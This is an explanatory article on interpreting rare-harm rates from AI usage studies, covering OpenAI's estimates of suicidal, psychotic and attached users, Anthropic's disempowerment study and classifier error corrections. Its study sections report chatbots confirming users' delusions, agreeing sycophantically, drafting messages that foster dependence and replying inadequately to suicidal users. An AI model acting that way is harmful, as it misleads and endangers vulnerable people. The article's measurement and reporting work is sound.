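# Communicating rare-harm rates from AI usage studies to the public

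## The parts of a rare-harm rate

Some companies that run AI chatbots search their records of what people type for signs of serious trouble, such as suicidal planning or psychosis. A *usage study* is a study of how people use an AI product, based on records of real conversations. A *rare-harm rate* is the small share of users, conversations or messages in which such a study finds signs of serious harm or risk. These rates are mostly well below 1%, but the products have so many users that a fraction of a percent can mean as many people as live in a big city.

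In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company described conversations that raise this kind of concern as "extremely rare". Two days later, Dawn reported the same estimate as about 1.2 million people in a news story titled *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*.

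Both versions are correct. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. But readers who see only the percentage may conclude that the problem barely exists, while those who see only the 1.2 million may think it is widespread. Psychologists call the second mistake *denominator neglect*, judging a risk by the number of cases and giving too little weight to the total. A writer needs to tell readers both that the problem is rare and that it affects many people.

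### Case, unit, period, population and method

A rate is a fraction whose *numerator* is the number of cases the study found and whose *denominator* is the total it examined. Neither number means much unless the reader knows what counted as a case, what the total consists of, how long a period and which people the study covered, and how it found the cases.

The first part of a rare-harm rate is the case, meaning what the rate counts. One sentence in an OpenAI post gives two rates that count different cases. The 0.15% figure covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% figure, which is for messages, covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, so it also includes thoughts of suicide without any plan.

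Rates also differ in their *unit of count*, the unit in the denominator, which can be messages, conversations or users. Suppose a man sends 200 messages in a week and mentions suicide in two of them. He adds one case to a count of users, but two cases and 198 non-cases to a count of messages. This is why a share of users is usually higher than a share of messages, even when both use the same definition of a case. OpenAI's phrase "extremely rare" refers to conversations, but the post gives no rate for conversations.

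A *base rate*, also called prevalence, is how common something is in a stated group over a stated period, so it is incomplete without the period. OpenAI's estimate covers one week. Multiplying it by 52 does not give a yearly figure, because some of the same people will show the same signs again in later weeks.

A rare-harm rate also depends on the group it covers. ChatGPT's users are not the general public, and a usage study may not cover all of them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran an automated pipeline over a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations to see what people use the product for. A summary from the United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, lists who was missing from that study: business and education accounts, users under 18, and people who had not logged in.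 Leaving out minors may matter little in a study of office writing, but a rare-harm rate that left them out would not measure distress among them. OpenAI's October post does not specify which kinds of account its "users active in a given week" include.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated dataset on ordinary ChatGPT use, describes these parts more fully. It states its unit (a sample of messages), its period (July 2024 to September 2026) and its population (four kinds of account that individuals usually manage themselves). It also includes a warning that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented.

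The last part of the rate is the method of detection. People can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, and privacy is a reason for them not to, so companies use a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories. In these studies it is usually a language model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used classifiers, without human review, on every conversation from a group of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and on a random sample of conversations from a comparison group.

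Classifiers make mistakes, and the terms for those mistakes are easiest to learn from an invented example. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users actually show a certain sign. A classifier marks 20 users, and 8 of them are real cases.

- The *flagged rate*, here the share of all users that the classifier marks, rightly or wrongly, is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The true rate is 0.1%.
- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
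- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked: 9,978 of 9,990, or about 99.9%.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 8 of 20, or 40%.

A classifier that is right about 99.9% of the unaffected users can still double the apparent size of the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The company does not say whether it adjusted its 0.15% figure for these false alarms.

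### From a rate to a number of people

The count of people or conversations that a rate implies at a given scale of use is the *absolute number*. The formula is short:

absolute number = rate × units in the period

For October 2025 this gives 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 users a week.

The rate and the user total came from different sources. OpenAI published the rate on 27 October in a post that contains no user total (Dawn mistakenly credited the post with both numbers). The total came from a keynote by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about three weeks earlier, as reported in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The event page from OpenAI (2025) also gives the figure, as "800M+". Anyone who multiplies the two numbers assumes that "users" means the same in both places.

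"Users" may not mean "people" in either the numerator or the denominator. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which says the researchers counted logged-in users by their login and everyone else by a browser cookie. A woman with two accounts therefore counts as two users. If she shows signs of suicidal planning in both accounts, the 1.2 million total includes her twice. If she shows them in only one, she appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, which makes the share among people higher than the share among accounts. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which effect is larger, so the careful wording is "about 1.2 million users, as OpenAI counts them".

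The rate and the total also have to use the same unit. The 0.05% is a share of messages, so multiplying it by 800 million users gives a meaningless 400,000. It has to be multiplied by a message total instead. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) reports over 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which would make roughly 1.3 million messages a day with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The estimate is rough because the total dates from June and the rate from October.

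Dates matter more as the time between the rate and the user count grows. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Applying the old 0.15% to the new total gives 1.8 million people, but that figure is a guess because it assumes that only the number of users has changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change.

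Rounding also makes the number of people uncertain. A reported 0.15% could be anything from 0.145% to 0.155%, which for exactly 800 million users means 1.16 to 1.24 million people. With the same number of decimal places, the relative error can be larger for smaller rates. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives this as 560,000 people, but rounding alone allows anything from 520,000 to 600,000.

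### Signs, bad replies and harm

Even if the 1.2 million figure is right, it counts users in whose chats a classifier found a sign of distress or risk. It doesn't show what the chatbot did to them, though people can easily read it that way.

A *sign* is something in the conversation, such as a user writing that he has decided to end his life and is putting his affairs in order. The model may respond well to this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similarly limited term, *disempowerment potential*, for features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not they did.

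A *bad reply* is something the model produces. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft above the house are stealing their thoughts, and the model gently answers that no aircraft can do that. If the model had agreed that the planes were after the user, the reply would have been bad even if the user had shrugged it off. OpenAI counts a reply as falling short when it does not fully comply with the company's own guidelines for the model's behaviour. That standard leaves room for judgement, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

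Companies look for bad answers in real traffic and also in *staged tests*, which are sets of prompts written or chosen to provoke bad answers. The *test failure rate* is the share of answers in a staged test that are bad. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, OpenAI warns that its error rates on them do not represent average use.

*Harm* is what happens to the person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and who died. A company's log would contain the thoughts she typed but not normally her death, because a log ends when the user stops typing.

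*Caused harm* is harm that would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without the model's replies. The Australian Psychological Society page reports one such allegation, by a family who say that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Establishing a claim like this requires working out what would have happened if the conversation had gone differently or had never taken place, which a rare-harm rate does not show. Replies can also prevent harm, and the 0.15% includes anyone who is alive because a good reply steered them towards a crisis line.

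### One rate in several formats

A percentage below 1 is hard to picture because it describes less than one person in a hundred. A *natural frequency* gives the risk as a count out of a stated group, such as 15 of every 10,000 weekly users, which also reminds readers of the other 9,985. The *1-in-X format* gives the risk as one case in a group whose size varies with the risk, here 1 in 667. A larger X means a smaller risk, so readers can easily get comparisons between two such figures backwards.

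| Format | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Possible psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Natural frequency | 15 of every 10,000 | 7 of every 10,000 |
| 1-in-X | 1 in 667 | 1 in 1,429 |
| Absolute number, at 800 million users | 1.2 million | 560,000 |

The entries in each column are numerically equal, apart from rounding, but experiments have found that people react differently to such formats.

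A change in a rate can also be described in relative or absolute terms. A fall from 2% to 1% is a *relative change* of 50% and an *absolute change* of one percentage point, or ten fewer cases in every thousand. Both are accurate, but the relative change nearly always sounds bigger and leaves out the starting rate. For example, OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut the rate of inadequate replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. That could be a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's post gives the 65% figure for real traffic but not the rate before or after the update, so readers cannot work out from it how many people at risk were still getting inadequate replies.

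## What the companies found in their chat logs

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rare-harm rates from their chat logs. OpenAI looked for people in a mental health crisis and people with an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and it counted users and messages. Anthropic looked mainly for exchanges in which its model, Claude, might mislead people or take over their decisions, and it counted conversations. Because the companies looked for different harms and counted them in different units, readers can't use the rates to rank the two products.

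### OpenAI's six estimates

OpenAI's post of October 2025 contains two estimates for each of three kinds of sign.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

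OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the features of sensitive conversations, which it used to decide what to count. The guide to attachment distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. The company gave no separate rate for depression because it reasoned that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. So a man who tells ChatGPT every night that he feels hopeless, but never mentions suicide, may not appear in the table.

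For psychosis or mania and for attachment, both columns use the same description of a case, so a reader can estimate how often an affected user shows these signs. With about 2.6 billion messages a day and 800 million weekly users, the average user sent roughly 23 messages a week. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with those signs, so each affected user sent an average of about three such messages a week (23 ÷ 7). The same calculation for attachment gives four or five. These averages are rough, and a few people may send far more. OpenAI does not say how many messages it takes for a user to count as a case.

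This calculation does not work for suicide, because only the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Someone who hints that he would rather not wake up tomorrow could add to the message count without adding to the user count. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts, explicit or implicit, but it must be at least 0.15% and is probably higher.

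The categories also overlap, since one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and heightened attachment. Adding the three user rates gives 0.37%, but that counts some people two or three times. The share of users with at least one of the signs is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they do not overlap at all. At 800 million users, that is 1.2 million to 3 million people.

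OpenAI said all six figures came from an initial analysis. Its post gives no sample size, margin of error, or breakdown by age or country. The company expected the estimates to change and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. If OpenAI reported 0.20% next year, the rise could come from more distress among users or a broader definition of distress.

### How Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations

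In Anthropic's main study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how often talking to Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this less familiar kind of harm *situational disempowerment*.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, and the comment might not reflect her position. That would distort her action but leave her beliefs and values intact.

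The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor is excellent.

The study had four steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025.
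2. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. It also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.
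4. Opus described the behaviour in the graded conversations, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers read these summaries instead of the chats.

The rates are shares of the full 1.5 million, so any conversation that Haiku removed by mistake counts as free of problems.

Other researchers might have defined these grades differently. For beliefs, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values, it means that the user systematically left moral judgement to Claude, as in the grading instructions' example of a user who asks more than 40 times in a conversation whether they are a good person. For actions, it means that the user left decisions to Claude across many areas of life. Under the instructions, a student having Claude write a science paper counts as "none", but having it write an ethics paper counts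 as "mild", because ethics involves the student's own values.

### How common each kind of potential was

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted values in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's post presenting the study. These rates correspond to about 1,100, 700 and 250 conversations in the sample. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. The table converts the post's figures to a common denominator.

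| Approximate number per 100,000 conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1,700 | 410 | 76 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1,400 | 480 | 48 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 2,100 | 880 | 17 |
| User vulnerability | 2,500 | 1,800 | 300 |

The rates depend heavily on the severity cut-off. Potential for distorted actions is the rarest of the three kinds at the severe level but the most common at the mild and moderate levels. Counting moderate cases as well as severe ones multiplies the figure for beliefs by about six and the figure for actions by about fifty. Readers who are told that fewer than one conversation in a thousand is affected need to know that this counts only severe cases.

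The three severe rates, one for each kind, add up to about 0.14%, and the share of conversations with at least one severe kind must lie between 0.076% and that total. The plain-language summary of *Who's in Charge?* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the figure as under 0.1% of conversations "overall". That is correct for any single kind, but it is correct for all three together only if many conversations were severe in more than one way.

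Severe vulnerability was the most common severe finding in the study, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations. It describes the user's situation, such as an acute crisis or a threat to their safety, rather than anything Claude did. Domestic abuse, bereavement, money trouble and suicidal thoughts appear in summaries of these conversations, often several at once. But most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm, so the 1 in 300 figure is not equivalent to OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning.

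Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200 conversations, or 0.08%. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment, because the units and definitions differ. In Anthropic's data, conversations with stronger amplifying factors were generally more likely to show disempowerment potential. A user in crisis may be easier to mislead, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

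### What the severe conversations contained

The summaries describe some of the cases behind the rates. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another group, users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude agreed. In both groups, the claims grew more elaborate as the conversation went on.

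Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and rarely from Claude making things up. Users usually asked for the agreement, and few checked whether the claims were true.

In a typical pattern among cases involving users' actions, Claude wrote messages to a love interest word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them, and users came back for the next one. The cases of severe dependence included people in a suicidal crisis who refused every suggestion to call a helpline or talk to another person and kept talking only to Claude.

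These summaries are better evidence of what happens than of how often it happens. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns in its guidance that the tool that produced them tends to describe conversations too negatively. A group's label can sound more serious than a typical conversation in it, and agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". The rates in the table don't depend on the labels, because Opus assigned grades on a fixed scale that included "none".

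### Signs that people were affected

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that a conversation had changed what someone believed or did. A user might tell Claude that it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and then confront the supposed conspirators. Another might send a message Claude had drafted and return to say that the message "wasn't me".

Signs that someone had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements.

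Opus checked for effects in every conversation where it had graded the potential as moderate or severe, so the conversations that showed signs of an effect are not necessarily a subset of the severe ones. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and roughly one in ten of those showed signs of an effect. For actions, it was about one in fifty of 13,172 conversations.

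The researchers think both percentages are too low. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false, and most of the users in these cases kept believing it. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude about it. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who asked for advice in one chat and described the consequences in a later one.

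These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the rate. The researchers had only a handful of real examples for checking the part of the system that detects effects. They argue that a system prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations than it did. That is reasonable, but when the rate is one in several thousand, even a small number of false alarms matters. It is fair to call the rate "probably a lower bound", which is close to the researchers' own wording, as long as the "probably" is kept.

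### Why the average can mislead

The potential for disempowerment varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

The paper gives no average for moderate and severe cases combined, but its counts imply one between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how much the three kinds overlap. The rate for relationships is therefore about four to nine times the average. The average includes both a person who uses Claude only to fix code and one who asks it every evening whether to leave her husband, so it describes neither of them well.

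A shift in the mix of topics can also change the overall rate by itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about relationships and 8 of those are cases, while the other 900 are about code and include none. The overall rate is 0.8%. If the number of coding conversations doubles, the same 8 cases are among 1,900 conversations and the rate drops to about 0.4%, although conversations about relationships are as risky as before.

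The topic figures combine moderate and severe cases, so setting "8% of relationship conversations" beside "1 in 1,300 conversations" makes the contrast look far larger than it is. The figures also differ between sources. For relationships, the first version of the paper gives about 8%, while the chart in Anthropic's post gives about 9.5%, and there are similar gaps for health and society. The post does not explain the difference, and the ICML abstract says only that rates are substantially higher in personal areas. Until Anthropic reconciles the two figures, "roughly 8% to 10%" is the safest wording.

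### Ratings and the trend over time

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The researchers could not say why the rate of disempowerment potential rose in rated conversations, and people who rate conversations are not typical users. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. As models improved, people may also have sent fewer complaints about simple errors, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise,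 because the rate also went up within the riskiest topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was spread over several months. It is safest to conclude only that disempowerment potential grew among rated conversations, since it is unknown whether it grew across all use of Claude.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, as one would expect if they regretted it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of these cases.

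### The June 2025 study of emotional conversations

This finding also affects how to read an older, more reassuring study, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It measured how often people turn to Claude for emotional or personal needs, including relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay.

Anthropic started with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and individual paid accounts. It removed requests to write stories, blog posts and other content, then kept the conversations that a classifier marked as emotional. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most of them were about advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less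 than 0.1%.

None of these figures is a rare-harm rate. Asking how to handle a difficult boss counts as an emotional conversation, though there is nothing wrong with it. The study left out the reinforcement of delusions and extreme patterns of use, and it covered only adults. The 2.9% is the share of conversations that were emotional, so a journalist would be wrong to report it as the share of users with emotional problems.

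The study looked for one possible sign of harm, whether users sounded worse as a conversation went on. Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three messages with their last three, in conversations where the user sent at least six. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but noted that people often open with their problem and discuss it more neutrally later, which would produce the same result.

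There are two further reasons for caution. An average over many conversations can rise even when a few go badly wrong, and a rare-harm rate is meant to capture those few. The later study also found that people whose beliefs Claude had distorted were pleased with their conversations, so a user may sound more cheerful by the end of a conversation even if it has led him to believe, for example, that he is a prophet.

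### Outside researchers and newer data

All the rates so far come from companies studying their own products. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that gave three outside groups limited access to its data (Anthropic, 2026). One group was at Stanford University, another was at the University of Oxford, and the third was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations.

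The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic passed on the resulting categories and their sizes. It could review the researchers' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being embarrassing.

The early results concern everyday use. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, users gave Claude a task with real consequences, such as one that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction while Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that users tended to feel more positive when Claude's tone was warm. METR is studying how much time Claude saves programmers. None of the three projects was designed to measure a rare-harm rate.

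The tool would have been poorly suited to measuring rare harms anyway. It drops every group below a minimum size, which protects privacy but may hide the rarest problems. It can also report problems that don't exist. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will report a fault every time. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. In its guidance, Anthropic says that the groups cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are, and it recommends fixed categories for that purpose.

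The outside researchers never saw the Claude conversations. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats where anyone can compare the answers with the text, but people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. The pilot let outsiders choose the questions for the first time, but they still could not check whether Claude had flagged a conversation correctly.

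OpenAI (2026) introduced its Signals data on ordinary ChatGPT use in February 2026. The data do not cover distress or harm, and they exclude people who give their age as under 18 or who have opted out of having their data used for training. A separate OpenAI report from October 2026 covers teenagers. Chakarian (2026) wrote about that report for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

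Both companies have given Transluce, an organisation that tests AI models, some information about real mental health conversations. In August 2026, Transluce released MHUsage, an anonymised dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. It used what it learned to make a large test of 77 model variants more realistic. The percentages from that test describe conversations with simulated users, so they are not rates from real use.

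### What chat logs can and cannot record

The great advantage of chat logs is their size. If a problem occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, a researcher who collects 1,000 will probably find no cases, while the December sample contained about 250 cases. A larger sample also reduces the effect of chance. For signs of distorted beliefs taking hold, the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in sampling, is only 0.045% to 0.052%. But this range does not allow for the classifier's mistakes, and adding more conversations would not remove them.

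Logs also contain things that people tell nobody else, recorded as they happen, but the logs lack context. One group of conversations in the December sample consisted of long roleplays about characters who were suicidal or had suffered abuse. Some users may have been working through their own lives and others writing fiction, and the text often didn't make clear which.

Anthropic also did not link conversations by the same person, so someone who returns to the same fear in 50 conversations can add 50 cases to its count. Neither company can tell from its logs what happened to users who stopped writing.

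Results for one product are also weak evidence about another, so applying Claude's rates to all chatbot users would be a guess. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies, because models respond differently and attract different people. According to Tech Policy Press, estimates of the number of Claude users range from 18 to 30 million, while Google claims more than 750 million for its Gemini chatbot. Software work makes up a large part of Claude's use, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that services built for companionship or therapy may see very different patterns.

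Finally, the logs include only people who used the chatbot, so researchers cannot tell from them what it caused. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, following them across many conversations and running randomised trials, in which people are assigned by chance to different versions of an AI system or to none at all.

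## How classifier errors, units and time change a small rate

Anthropic's rates count every conversation the classifier flagged, including those it flagged by mistake, and OpenAI's rates may do the same. A few mistakes hardly change the rate of a common problem, but they can badly distort a rate as small as 0.15%.

### A worked example

If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) really show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 135 of them and misses 15. It also classifies the other 99,850 users, and its specificity determines how many of them it flags wrongly.

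| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 135 | about 10 | 0.145% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 135 | about 100 | 0.235% | 57% |
| 99% | 135 | about 1,000 | 1.13% | 12% |

All three classifiers identify the same 135 affected people. They differ only in how many unaffected users they wrongly flag, and unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 600 to 1. At 99% specificity, the classifier flags about 1,130 people in total, which makes the problem look more than seven times its real size.

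The flagged rate in the first row is nearly right partly by luck, because the 10 false alarms almost make up for the 15 missed cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the two kinds of error cancel for a language-model judge (a language model that grades text). With the figures in the second row, they cancel if about 1% of users are true cases. The flagged rate is too high below that point, where most rare-harm rates lie, and too low above it.

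False alarms can raise a measured rate by more than its true size, while missed cases can at most lower it to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are not violations. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in a rare problem as suspect until staff have checked the cases behind it.

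### Precision in tests and in real use

In the first footnote of its October 2025 post, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that correctly classified 99.9% of sick people and 99.9% of healthy people would, among a million people, correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but its post reports neither the precision nor the sensitivity of its classifiers, so readers cannot tell how many of the 0.15% are real cases or how many real cases that figure leaves out.

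A study by the health company Verily illustrates the trade-off. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested Verily's crisis filter on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis or abuse. The filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. OpenAI's public moderation tool, which they also tested, raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages. (OpenAI's October post does not name the classifiers behind its estimates.)

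The Verily filter's precision in this test was 99%, but only because half the messages were about crises. The researchers calculated what the precision would be if crises were rarer, using results from this test and from a second dataset of 794 messages, on which the filter's specificity was only 85.9%.

| Share of messages about a crisis | Precision, simulated messages | Precision, second dataset |
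|---|---|---|
| About 50%, as in the tests | 99% | 88% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3.4% |

The same calculation for a rate of 0.15% gives a precision of about 16% for the simulated messages and 1% for the second dataset. Even the 38% is uncertain, with a range of 20% to 57%, because it depends on a specificity that the researchers estimated from seven false alarms. A classifier can also have high precision and still miss most cases. At a crisis rate of 0.5%, OpenAI's moderation tool would have a precision of 68% on messages like the simulated ones, well above the Verily filter's, but it missed more than half of the crises.

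Measurements from real conversations are scarce. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1.0%). A language-model judge flagged all six, plus five others. Despite a specificity of 99.2%, its precision was only 55%, and it flagged 1.8% of conversations, almost double the clinicians' rate. Slingshot had deliberately tuned the judge to risk false alarms rather than miss cases, because clinicians review what it flags. That setting is sensible for finding people in danger, but it inflates estimates of how common such conversations are.

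The rate also depended heavily on the cut-off, the number of times the judge model had to flag a conversation for it to count. The model classified each conversation four times, and its results sometimes differed. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, it flagged 576 (5.8%) at least once but only 258 (2.6%) at least three times.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Researchers who know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged rate, which consists of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it marked by mistake:

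flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second row of the worked example, the top of the fraction is 0.00235 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00135 and the bottom is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives a true rate of 0.0015, or 0.15%. The correction estimates how many users are affected, but it can't identify which of the flagged users they are.

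Corrections of this kind can change a result substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a language model that searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. After correction, the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, a relative drop of 22%. The share with signs of homelessness, which were rarer, fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, a relative drop of 70%.

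People outside OpenAI can't correct the 0.15% in this way, but they can calculate what it would mean under different assumptions. The table gives the results if 0.15% is an uncorrected flagged rate and ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

| Assumed specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 90% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17% (1.3 million) | 0.30% (2.4 million) |
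| 99.99% | 0.16% (1.2 million) | 0.28% (2.2 million) |
| 99.95% | 0.11% (0.9 million) | 0.20% (1.6 million) |
| 99.9% | 0.06% (0.4 million) | 0.10% (0.8 million) |

The specificity can't be much below 99.85%, because false alarms alone would then exceed 0.15% of users. Even within that limit, the true number given the published figure could be below half a million people a week or above two million.

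At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate, the share of non-cases that the model wrongly marks, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.15%, that means a false-alarm rate of 0.015% or more, which is a specificity of 99.985% or less. By a common rule of thumb, if reviewers check *n* non-cases and find no false alarms, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in *n*. To show that it is below 0.015%, they would have to check 20,000 non-cases and find no false alarms.

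Checking only the cases the classifier flagged takes much less work. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out that this gives the precision, but not the share of cases the classifier missed or the true rate. It does give a minimum for the true rate. In the worked example, multiplying the flagged rate of 0.235% by the precision of 57% gives about 0.135%, the share of users who are true cases and were flagged. A company could publish that figure as "at least 0.135%" without knowing the classifier's sensitivity.

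Missed cases are the main problem when a classifier finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in automated agents that handle transactions. A rate of zero from such a judge is hardly any evidence that faults are rare. If a classifier for psychosis were as poor, a very low flagged rate would not be reassuring either.

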